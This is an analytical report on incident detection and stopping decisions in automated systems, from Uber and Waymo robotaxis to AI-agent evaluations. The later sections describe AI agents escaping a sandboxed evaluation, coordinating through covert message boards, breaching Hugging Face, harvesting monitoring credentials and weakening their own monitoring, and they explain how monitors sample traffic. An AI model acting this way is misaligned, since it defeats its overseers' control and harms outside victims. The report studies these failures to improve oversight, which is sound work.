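The police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, the driver would have had to brake fully no later than about 1.1 seconds before impact to stop in time. Nineteen minutes earlier, the system had warned her that it was disengaging, and she had taken control three seconds later. If she had needed three seconds again, an alert would have had to sound 4.1 seconds before impact to be useful. At that point, the system still classified the woman as a stationary vehicle outside the car's path.

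Automatic braking would have needed less time. Uber's setup switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver was looking away and did nothing, the simulated car avoided the collision in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result.

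She had been streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system because it usually works. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

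Before the crash, Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars. An inward-facing camera recorded the remaining driver, but the company rarely checked the recordings. After the crash, it brought back the second person and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time. It also changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake even when braking can only make a crash less severe.

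### Why attention fades

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments prompted by wartime radar operators missing faint signals late in their watches. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face, one small jump per second, for two hours. The pointer made a double jump twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, and they had to press a key each time. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each later one. When Mackworth gave people a break every half-hour, their performance held up.

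Mackworth's volunteers watched the clock for a signal that came every two and a half minutes on average, while a safety driver may go for days without a real emergency. A road is more interesting than a blank clock, and the danger is real, so Mackworth's percentages don't apply directly to safety drivers. But the Tempe driver had been on public roads for 39 minutes when the car hit the woman, longer than Mackworth's volunteers kept up their best performance.

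Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, drew on this research in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). A company automates a task because a machine does it better than a person, then asks the person to check that the machine is doing it properly. The operator also gets less practice at controlling the process by hand, yet has to do so when conditions are unusual and the automation has failed. Bainbridge described operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, whereas a safety driver has to take over without such preparation.

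The Tempe driver broke Uber's rules, and a driver who followed them might have saved the woman's life. But Bainbridge's argument explains why Uber should have expected some drivers to stop watching, and why rules alone were a weak safeguard.

### Reaching the controls and understanding the road

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of how quickly people take over from automated driving. The average time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People took longer when holding a device such as a phone, and were faster when the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover.

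Takeover time usually ends when the driver first brakes, steers or otherwise takes control, so it doesn't measure whether the driver understood what was happening. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) tested understanding separately in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* They showed people animated traffic scenes lasting from 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan and judge their speeds. People placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds.

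A driver can therefore have both hands on the wheel after three seconds without knowing how fast a car is approaching in the next lane. Steady steering takes even longer to recover, about 35 to 40 seconds after taking over in a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014).

To brake for a person straight ahead, a driver needs to do little more than see the person, but to swerve safely, the driver must also know what is in the next lane. In Tempe, braking would have been enough. A company that gives its safety drivers three seconds is leaving them enough time to brake, at best.

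### The San Francisco power failure

Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. In uncertain situations, a car can request advice from a remote agent. The agent doesn't drive the car, and the car can reject the advice, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half work in the Philippines, according to a Senate inquiry covered in Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Network delays differed between robotaxi companies, which apparently set their own limits for safe delay.

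On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced this check as a precaution in its early days. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many questions at once that the agents fell behind, and some cars waited in traffic for an answer.

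SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That would be about half of Waymo's national fleet, so the figure may count stops rather than separate cars. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, and one of them held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for police and firefighters, and in one case the company took almost an hour to respond.

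Some robotaxis were blocking others. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

### What happens when the whole fleet asks for help

A hypothetical fleet of 600 cars has ten remote agents. Each agent needs 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day, each car sends one question an hour, or ten a minute across the fleet, and fewer than 4% of the cars have to wait for a free agent.

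Then the power fails in an area containing 200 of the cars. Each of them now asks a question after every five minutes of driving, while the other 400 ask as often as before:

| | Normal day | Power failure |
|---|---|---|
| Questions a minute, if no car had to wait | 10 | 47 |
| Answers a minute, at most | 20 | 20 |
| Time a car stands still per question | 30 seconds | About 9 minutes |
| Cars standing still at any moment | 5 | About 180 |

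At first the queue grows by 27 cars a minute. Growth slows because waiting cars send no new requests, and the queue stops growing once the moving cars send requests only as fast as the agents can answer them. By then, a car in the dark area waits nine minutes for every five it drives. About 50 of the 180 stationary cars are outside the dark area, stopped because they share the same queue.

Ten agents are more than enough when cars send questions for unrelated reasons. If the questions arrive at random, more than 20 come in the same minute only about once in 600 minutes. In a power failure, hundreds of cars send questions at once for the same reason. The operator would need at least 24 agents to keep up, and most of them would have little to do on any other day.

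Growth can make the problem worse. A fleet of 6,000 cars would generate about 100 questions a minute on a normal day, usually between 90 and 110. A manager who looked only at normal days could reasonably employ 65 agents instead of 100, since 65 can answer 130 questions a minute. If the power then failed for a third of the cars, the fleet would need 467 answers a minute. That is 3.6 times what the staff could handle, compared with 2.3 times in the smaller fleet.

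Waymo chose to reduce the number of questions by giving its cars information about regional power failures, so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. In the invented fleet, the affected cars would have to send questions a third as often for ten agents just to keep pace. The drawback is that people check fewer decisions when traffic is least normal. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but agents confirmed some of them, so the total doesn't show how the cars would have done without those checks.

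Waymo had also paused its service in the area during the failure and told its cars to pull over and park. A parked car can wait without blocking an ambulance, so parking early reduces harm even if the queue for help is just as long. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company described extra training for hotline staff and a new system for deciding which problems to handle first. Its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars in operation, although Waymo had published worldwide figures two weeks earlier.

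### School buses in Austin

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo explains why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. The cars already had a feature meant to keep them from obstructing buses. After a software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, some wrongly calculated that they were blocking a bus and drove on to get out of its way.

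| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The new software reaches most of the fleet |
| September 22 | Waymo's monitoring records the first case it later links to the fault |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation after media reports of a case in Atlanta |
| October 30 | A Waymo safety committee decides to release an urgent fix |
| November 5 to 17 | The fix reaches all the cars in stages |
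| November 20 | Austin's school district asks Waymo to stop driving at school travel times |
| December 2 | Waymo decides to conduct a recall, which it files on December 10 |

The fix was complete 56 days after the first known case, including 12 days for the rollout. The school district was also slow to detect the violations. Its bus drivers had not reported any, and it found them by reviewing bus video after the Atlanta case, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

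In its letter of November 20, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin ISD counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after November 5, when Waymo wrote to reassure the district about its software updates. In one of these, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

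Four days later, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to pause. It said the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall of 3,067 cars required no new repair because every car already had the update.

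The violations continued, and by mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The fault behind the recall may not explain all of them, because Waymo says the fault first appeared with software it deployed widely in mid-September, and the district has video of violations from the first week of classes in August.

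A remote agent caused or contributed to at least one of the later violations. On January 12, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) says the car sent a remote agent in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Investigators have not yet determined the probable cause. Because the car was stopped, the agent had more time than a safety driver usually gets, but still gave the wrong answer.

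### The decision to keep operating

Waymo's comparison with human drivers is worth taking seriously. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on January 12. If Waymo's cars pass buses less often than people do, sending its passengers to ordinary taxis could put more children at risk. A pause would also have lost the company about eight hours of business each school day, including both rush hours.

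On November 20, three days after the rollout ended, there was little evidence that the repair had worked. The five recent violations didn't prove that it had failed, because some may have involved cars that hadn't yet received the update. The district recorded five more violations over the next eight weeks, or roughly one per school week excluding holidays, compared with 1.5 before. With so few cases, chance alone could explain the difference.

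Under the stopping rule from the Knight Capital case, even a moderate probability that the repair had failed could justify a pause, because running over a child is irreversible. The district asked for a pause in one city at certain hours, a much smaller disruption than shutting down the service. Waymo could have accepted the pause for a few weeks and put safety drivers in some cars to see how the new software behaved around buses. This would have tested the repair better than continuing without safety drivers and waiting for the district to review its video.

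In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. But the period after the fix is about a year and the period before it only about two months, so this doesn't show that the cars got worse. Waymo told Reuters it had received no citations since March 2026. If incidents stopped then too, the fix was not enough, and something Waymo did later may have worked better.

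### Freeway pauses and the overall safety record

Waymo has paused parts of its service for other faults. In May 2026 it stopped freeway rides because its cars were entering construction zones, and suspended service in Georgia and Texas because cars were driving into flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars over the construction zone problem. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that it was offering freeway rides again by July.

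On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. Waymo then stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets too, though it continued testing with people behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The pause in May had prevented further incursions while it lasted, but the repair made during it was inadequate.

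Waymo claims that its cars overall have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers over the same distance, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). These figures depend on how the company chose the human drivers for comparison, but even a considerably smaller advantage would be a good reason not to shut down the whole service over one fault.

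The crash figures can't show whether the school-bus repair worked. Waymo says none of the violations linked to that fault caused a collision, so the crash rate doesn't include them. It also leaves out cases where a stationary robotaxi blocks an ambulance without a crash. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. With that number, the regulator could calculate the share of encounters in which a car broke the law and compare that share before and after each update.

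## OpenAI's July 2026 agent incident: early alerts and a late stop

Austin's school district, not Waymo, found many of the school-bus violations by reviewing its own video. An outsider also reported OpenAI's July 2026 incident first. Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that somebody had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it, although its staff had seen signs of trouble in late May, on June 27 and on July 5.

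OpenAI was using these agents to measure how well its models can hack, not to serve customers. In the evaluation, called ExploitGym, an agent must turn a software flaw into a working attack. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it. Both ran without their usual safeguards so that the test would show their full ability. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

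The case is still relevant to anyone who runs a live system. OpenAI's staff received alerts about the agents and could stop them, and the harm fell on people outside the test. A company that runs a coding agent in a staging environment also relies on that environment being separate from outside systems, and this kind of separation failed at PocketOS.

### From the first message to the stop

OpenAI published a technical report on August 26 with a timeline in UTC:

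| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| About May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team sees some of this and some of the messages |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity knocks out an internal service, and responders find that agents had taken control of it |
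| July 7 | OpenAI restarts its cyber evaluations after rebuilding the service |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A security alert arrives at 12:03, and staff begin stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |
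| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in, which it announces the next day |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody at OpenAI ended this attack. Two researchers from METR, which tests AI models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many runs had finished by the morning of July 12, and that activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. The stop on July 19 ended a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own research systems.

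Counting by calendar date, the warnings left this much time:

| Signal | Days until Hugging Face's data first leaked | Days until OpenAI began the stop |
|---|---|---|
| First message between agents, May 12 | 60 | 68 |
| Internal team's sighting, about May 26 | 46 | 54 |
| Security alert, June 27 | 14 | 22 |
| Outage investigation, July 5 | 6 | 14 |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, July 16 | Already leaked | 3 |
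| Security alert, July 19 | Already leaked | 5.5 hours |

Detection accounted for a different share of the delay in each fault. Someone at OpenAI noticed the unexpected communication about two weeks after it began, so most of the following eight weeks were decision delay. In the July escape, agents were on the internet at 00:06 on July 8, and no alert came for another eleven and a half days.

Even in the last five and a half hours, while staff were investigating the alert on July 19, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and similar secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

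### What staff knew and what is hindsight

The alert on June 27 was for a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones answer. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also found that supposedly separate agents were using Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages, to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. They apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the evening before. OpenAI says it discovered this on July 5.

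Responders took Artifactory offline on July 5. They then removed a shared password, blocked the route the agents had used and rebuilt the service. But the response leaders did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although on-call staff had traced it eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May.

Nobody on July 7 could have known that a separate, undiscovered flaw would let the agents out again. The repair looked sound because three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service had failed on July 6, but it held for at most about a day of renewed testing. Agents had also used other people's Hugging Face accounts in May. That looks like a warning sign now, but OpenAI doesn't say that anyone noticed at the time.

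OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says "should have". The stronger wording fits June 27 better than July 19, when staff stopped the evaluation within hours. On June 27, responders already had evidence that two of the test's basic conditions, separate agents and a closed network, were failing.

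### How staff classified the June alert

Finding the source of an alert doesn't establish that the behaviour was allowed. Responders found that a hacking evaluation had caused the port sweep. A port sweep is not surprising in such a test, so they could reasonably feel that they had explained the alert.

An invented example shows how much more informative messages between separate agents can be than port sweeps. Suppose 1% of hacking evaluations lead to attacks on somebody's real systems. Port sweeps occur in all of those and in 90% of the harmless ones, so seeing a sweep raises the probability of an attack only from 1% to 1.1%. Messages between separate agents occur in half of the evaluations that lead to attacks and in 1% of the harmless ones. If the two signs are independent within each group, seeing both raises the probability to 36%. Under the stopping rule from the Knight Capital case,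 the operator should then stop unless the loss from a needless stop would be more than about half the loss from carrying on.

OpenAI's later remedies suggest that its staff had no rule giving the messages this weight. Its new protocol will list unauthorised coordination between agents among the behaviours that require escalation. OpenAI also concedes that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security team looks for intruders and stolen data, and an alignment researcher might see agents leaving each other notes as an interesting finding to study later. The lack of a rule is the best-supported explanation for the June decision, but the evidence is indirect, because companies often write rules after an accident whether or not a missing rule caused it.

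The on-call staff's reasoning would be better evidence, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the technical report contains essentially none of OpenAI employees' reasoning. The report gives the June 27 advice in one sentence, with no reason, and omits how many similar alerts the on-call staff had handled that month. Clearing this alert was an ordinary mistake if they had already cleared 200 harmless port sweeps from hacking tests, but it is much harder to defend if this was the first to come with a message board.

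### Who could stop or restart the evaluation

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI says they "advised" this, which leaves unclear who made the decision and whether that person had heard about the message board.

OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, so its staff were probably unsure in June who had that authority. Lack of authority can't be the whole explanation, though. On July 5 responders cut off many researchers' access to a shared service within hours, and on July 19 they stopped the evaluation the same day they received the alert. Staff could act when they saw a compromised server, but in June they seem to have lacked a reason they considered good enough.

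The restart on July 7 deserves as much attention as the advice of June 27, because OpenAI ran the same kind of evaluation again only two days after agents had taken control of an internal service. The technical report doesn't identify who approved the restart or what evidence they asked for. A security engineer could confirm that the known route was closed, but the people who train the models also needed to examine why the agents had been looking for one.

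### Signals that nobody put together

OpenAI admits that it failed to connect the signals it had. One team saw the messages and the internet access in May, and on-call staff saw the messages in June, but the leaders handling the July outage knew about neither discovery. A single incident record, searchable by evaluation or service name, might have been enough to connect these signals.

Once OpenAI and Hugging Face compared what they had found, they quickly connected the two incidents. On July 20 OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. Hugging Face also had the internet name of OpenAI's Artifactory service in its investigation records. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only to ask whether OpenAI was itself a victim. If it had also asked for the addresses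 involved in the attack, and Hugging Face had been ready to share them, they might have found the connection three days sooner. This, too, is clear only in hindsight, and by July 17 finding the connection would mainly have protected OpenAI's own systems.

Wijk and colleagues cannot confirm or refute any of these explanations. They spent six days at OpenAI and focused on July 7 to 13, a period that OpenAI defined, according to a blog post by Greenblatt (2026). It begins ten days after the earlier alert, which didn't lead to a stop, and ends six days before the alert that did. Their scope excluded the incidents during training, OpenAI's investigation process and its remedies.

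Their findings do show that the July activity was conspicuous. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in a little over five days, roughly 550 an hour, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents wrote openly in their reasoning that they were doing something unauthorised. OpenAI already had monitors that read this kind of reasoning. It used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. Like Knight Capital, OpenAI needed somebody looking in the right place more than it needed sensitive statistics.

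### Whether odd behaviour had become normal

Normalisation of deviance fits this case better than it fits nH Predict, because here staff examined a warning and judged it acceptable. In a September statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that before the Hugging Face attack it had seen early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways. It had published some of them, and had treated a separate episode, which it calls the "wiki incident", as another case of the kind it had already described. A familiar label can make a new event seem less urgent, especially when the earlier events did no serious harm.

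Grande (2026), in *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*, reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleging at least 80 other cyber incidents involving the company's agents. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report based on NBC News, adds that OpenAI allegedly admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but made only 27 public. No court has tested these claims.

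If the number is right, staff who had seen dozens of such episodes may have stopped treating them as warnings. But if nearly all of them ended without serious harm, a tired engineer on call had some reason to expect the next one to end the same way. The dates also matter, because incidents after June 27 cannot have influenced what staff thought that day.

One decision in June, without the reasons behind it, doesn't establish a pattern. Outsiders would need to see the earlier episodes in order and what staff concluded about each. METR has asked for investigations of this kind, led or reviewed by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

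### Whether an earlier stop would have helped

Stopping the evaluation on June 27 would not have been enough to prevent the July attack. OpenAI restarted its evaluations on July 7 after a repair, and agents were on the internet again almost immediately. A stop gives the operator time to investigate, so its benefit depends on what people learn before they restart. With an extra week, OpenAI's staff might have found the May sighting and switched on the monitors the company was using elsewhere, or they might have made the same repair a week sooner, with the same result.

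A stop in late May could have achieved more, because OpenAI was training new research models in May and June, including the one behind most of the attack. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems outside their task and for improvising ways to communicate, which probably made the July behaviour more likely. Rebuilding Artifactory on July 6 erased the agents' messages but did not change the model's weights. Within two days, agents had built another message board by a different method.

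The same problem complicated the final shutdown. Responders began stopping the evaluation on July 19 and had blocked new launches by the next day, but the research model and its relatives were also running elsewhere. OpenAI reported that these were shut down by July 23, stopped all related training and use on July 25, and found one more version still running on July 29. The execution delay for the whole model family was therefore about ten days. Even after a fast decision, an operator can't stop a model quickly without knowing every place it is running.

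### The UK institute's one-hour stop

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident the same month. It was comparing two simulated networks by having agents try to break into them, and had deliberately given the agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI's *Incident Report* describes no resulting harm, partly because a volunteer maintainer of one targeted project rejected an agent's malicious code.

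The institute ended every run within an hour of the alert. But the activity had begun on July 25 and the alert came on the morning of July 28:

| | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned activity before the alert | 11.5 days from the July 8 escape | Between about 2 and 3.5 days |
| From the alert to the stop | 5.5 hours until staff began stopping runs | Less than 1 hour until all runs had ended |
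| Source of the alert | General security monitoring | General security monitoring |
| Size of the evaluation | Tens of thousands of agents | 122 runs |

In both cases, the time after the alert was about 2% of the total or less. Reacting twice as fast would have saved AISI half an hour, while a monitor that detected the activity halfway through would have saved a day or more. AISI accepts this. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and it is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions as they happen.

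AISI's quick response is still worth copying. The team running the evaluation began reading the agents' records within minutes, so the people judging the agents' actions knew what the agents were supposed to do. They stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models before they knew the extent of the problem.

They also had an easier decision than OpenAI's staff had in June, because the reviewers soon found an agent targeting a real outside project and OpenAI had announced its own incident a week earlier. AISI was also quicker than OpenAI was on July 19, which is the fairer comparison, but it had far fewer agents to stop.

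AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it also admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Nothing alerts operators when an old approval goes out of date, so someone has to schedule a review.

### What the later pauses cost

In August, OpenAI stopped much more work than anyone had proposed stopping in June. It paused reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. In September, it wrote in *Path to Astra* that the pause lasted two weeks and the large run restarted on August 28. Staff moved to security and alignment work, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also delayed the release of its next model, Astra. OpenAI says all this came "at significant cost and delays to frontier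 research", but gives no figure.

The cost of the pause is hard to estimate from outside OpenAI. Computers that aren't training one model can do other work, and OpenAI used part of the time for smaller training runs and evaluations. Strengthening the test environment would have taken engineers' time even without a pause. Delaying a new product may have cost the most, and how much depends on what competitors released in the meantime.

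An operator can compare a small early stop with a large late one using only rough estimates of how disruptive each would be. Suppose a long pause in training is 100 times as disruptive as halting one evaluation for two days. The early halt is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the long pause by more than one percentage point. Counting the harm to Hugging Face would strengthen the case for halting early. But halting an evaluation after every odd event disrupts work each time, so the operator has to be able to tell a port sweep from a message board.

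OpenAI paused again in September. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened containment, according to a Spanish-language article, Diario TI's *OpenAI*. The pause was broad even though the company had found the problem early. Early detection doesn't always make stopping less disruptive, but it does mean that the operator takes on the disruption before an outsider gets hurt.

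### How OpenAI changed its monitoring

By late August, OpenAI required that the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol be monitored in all training and evaluations that use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. After an alert of the highest severity, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

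In June, the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, it would stop unless they could show that the alert was false. The rule's effect therefore depends on what counts as a false alert. The port sweep on June 27 was real, and responders correctly identified where it came from. If knowing which test caused an alert is enough to dismiss it, the evaluation would have continued under the new rule too.

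An hour can also be too long. On July 11, Hugging Face's credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes after the first leak. The rule would have protected Hugging Face only if the alert had come earlier, such as when the agents first reached the internet. OpenAI is working on stopping evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert, and eventually on automatic shutdown for severe cases.

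In an account published on October 29, OpenAI described replaying the July records through its new monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The technical report says agents were on the internet 76 hours before the first leak, so the replay seems to date the escape from some later event. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI had also tuned its monitors on this incident, so it knew what to look for. The September case is better evidence because the monitors had to detect new behaviour, but it is a single success, and an announcement would not include any misses.

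The new system works in stages to save compute. Classifiers that need little compute check the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns and pass what they find to a second model, which reads the agent's reasoning and actions. Automated investigators then examine the serious cases before a person is paged.

The first stage is the weak point, because later stages cannot examine what it misses. OpenAI therefore also sends a random 5% of unflagged traffic to the next stage. If the classifiers cannot detect some new kind of misbehaviour and it occurs in *n* separate samples of traffic, the chance that at least one reaches the next stage is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one case, about half for 14 and 90% for 45. The random sample would almost certainly have included something from the hundreds of agents in July, but it offers little protection against one agent acting alone.

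### Checking that a monitor still works

A monitor may raise no alerts because the system is healthy or because the monitor has stopped working. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened monitoring in code they were editing during ordinary programming work (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, 2026). OpenAI now plans to require a documented case that monitoring is adequate for every category of work its agents do, and to automatically shut down any work that does not meet that requirement.

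A document can show that somebody installed a monitor, but to find out whether it still works, an operator can plant known examples of bad behaviour and count how many it catches. Suppose a working monitor catches 90% of them and the operator plants ten a day, evenly spaced. The chance of it missing any given two in a row would be only 1%, so if the monitor stopped working, the operator would have good reason to suspect it within about five hours.

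A weakened monitor takes longer to detect. If the catch rate falls from 90% to 70% and the operator accepts one false alarm per 1,000 planted examples, the CUSUM formula used for the graded chat answers gives a detection delay of about 45 examples, or four and a half days. More frequent tests would shorten the delay. But paging an engineer at night for every planted example will cause alert fatigue, so most tests should end before the page goes out. A few unannounced tests should include the page and the engineer's response, because the June alert reached a person and the failure came after that.

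The test also has to run somewhere the agents can't change. An agent that can edit the monitor's code may also be able to edit the test, and in July agents obtained credentials for the security tool monitoring them. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes that regularly test its controls. These will be more useful if the team running them is separate, uses its own passwords, and has the authority to stop the agents when the controls don't respond to a probe.

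## What the EU AI Act and NIST ask of operators

OpenAI wrote its new monitoring rules itself and can change them, but from December 2027 the EU AI Act will require some operators to monitor their systems, keep logs and suspend a system that may be harming people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a report on monitoring, but the report imposes no duties.

### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

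The Act divides the operator's role between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. A company that builds an AI system for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

Most duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is usually high-risk if the Act's Annex III lists its purpose, such as recruitment, education, credit assessment or law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an independent assessment under the EU laws in Annex I. A sepsis alert sold in Europe might well be high-risk. ChatGPT and Claude Code are not high-risk in ordinary use, and separate vehicle rules cover most of what robotaxis do.

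The duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2, 2028 for Annex I products.

The explanation of the delay covers human oversight (Article 14) and deployers' duties (Article 26), but not providers' monitoring (Article 72) or incident reports (Article 73), which are in a different chapter. The rules that define a high-risk system are also postponed, so Articles 72 and 73 will probably apply to few systems before the same dates.

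If a system is already on the market when the EU AI Act's requirements take effect, it and any new copies stay exempt until its design changes significantly. A provider therefore has a reason to put off such a change, even if it would improve an ageing model.

Official guidance is still limited. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Commission must publish guidance on providers' monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by September 2, 2027. In September 2025, it released draft guidance on incident reports (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

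### What the law requires of people

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text on human oversight, which is mainly a design rule for providers. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to detect anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output
- halt the system safely, for example with a stop button.

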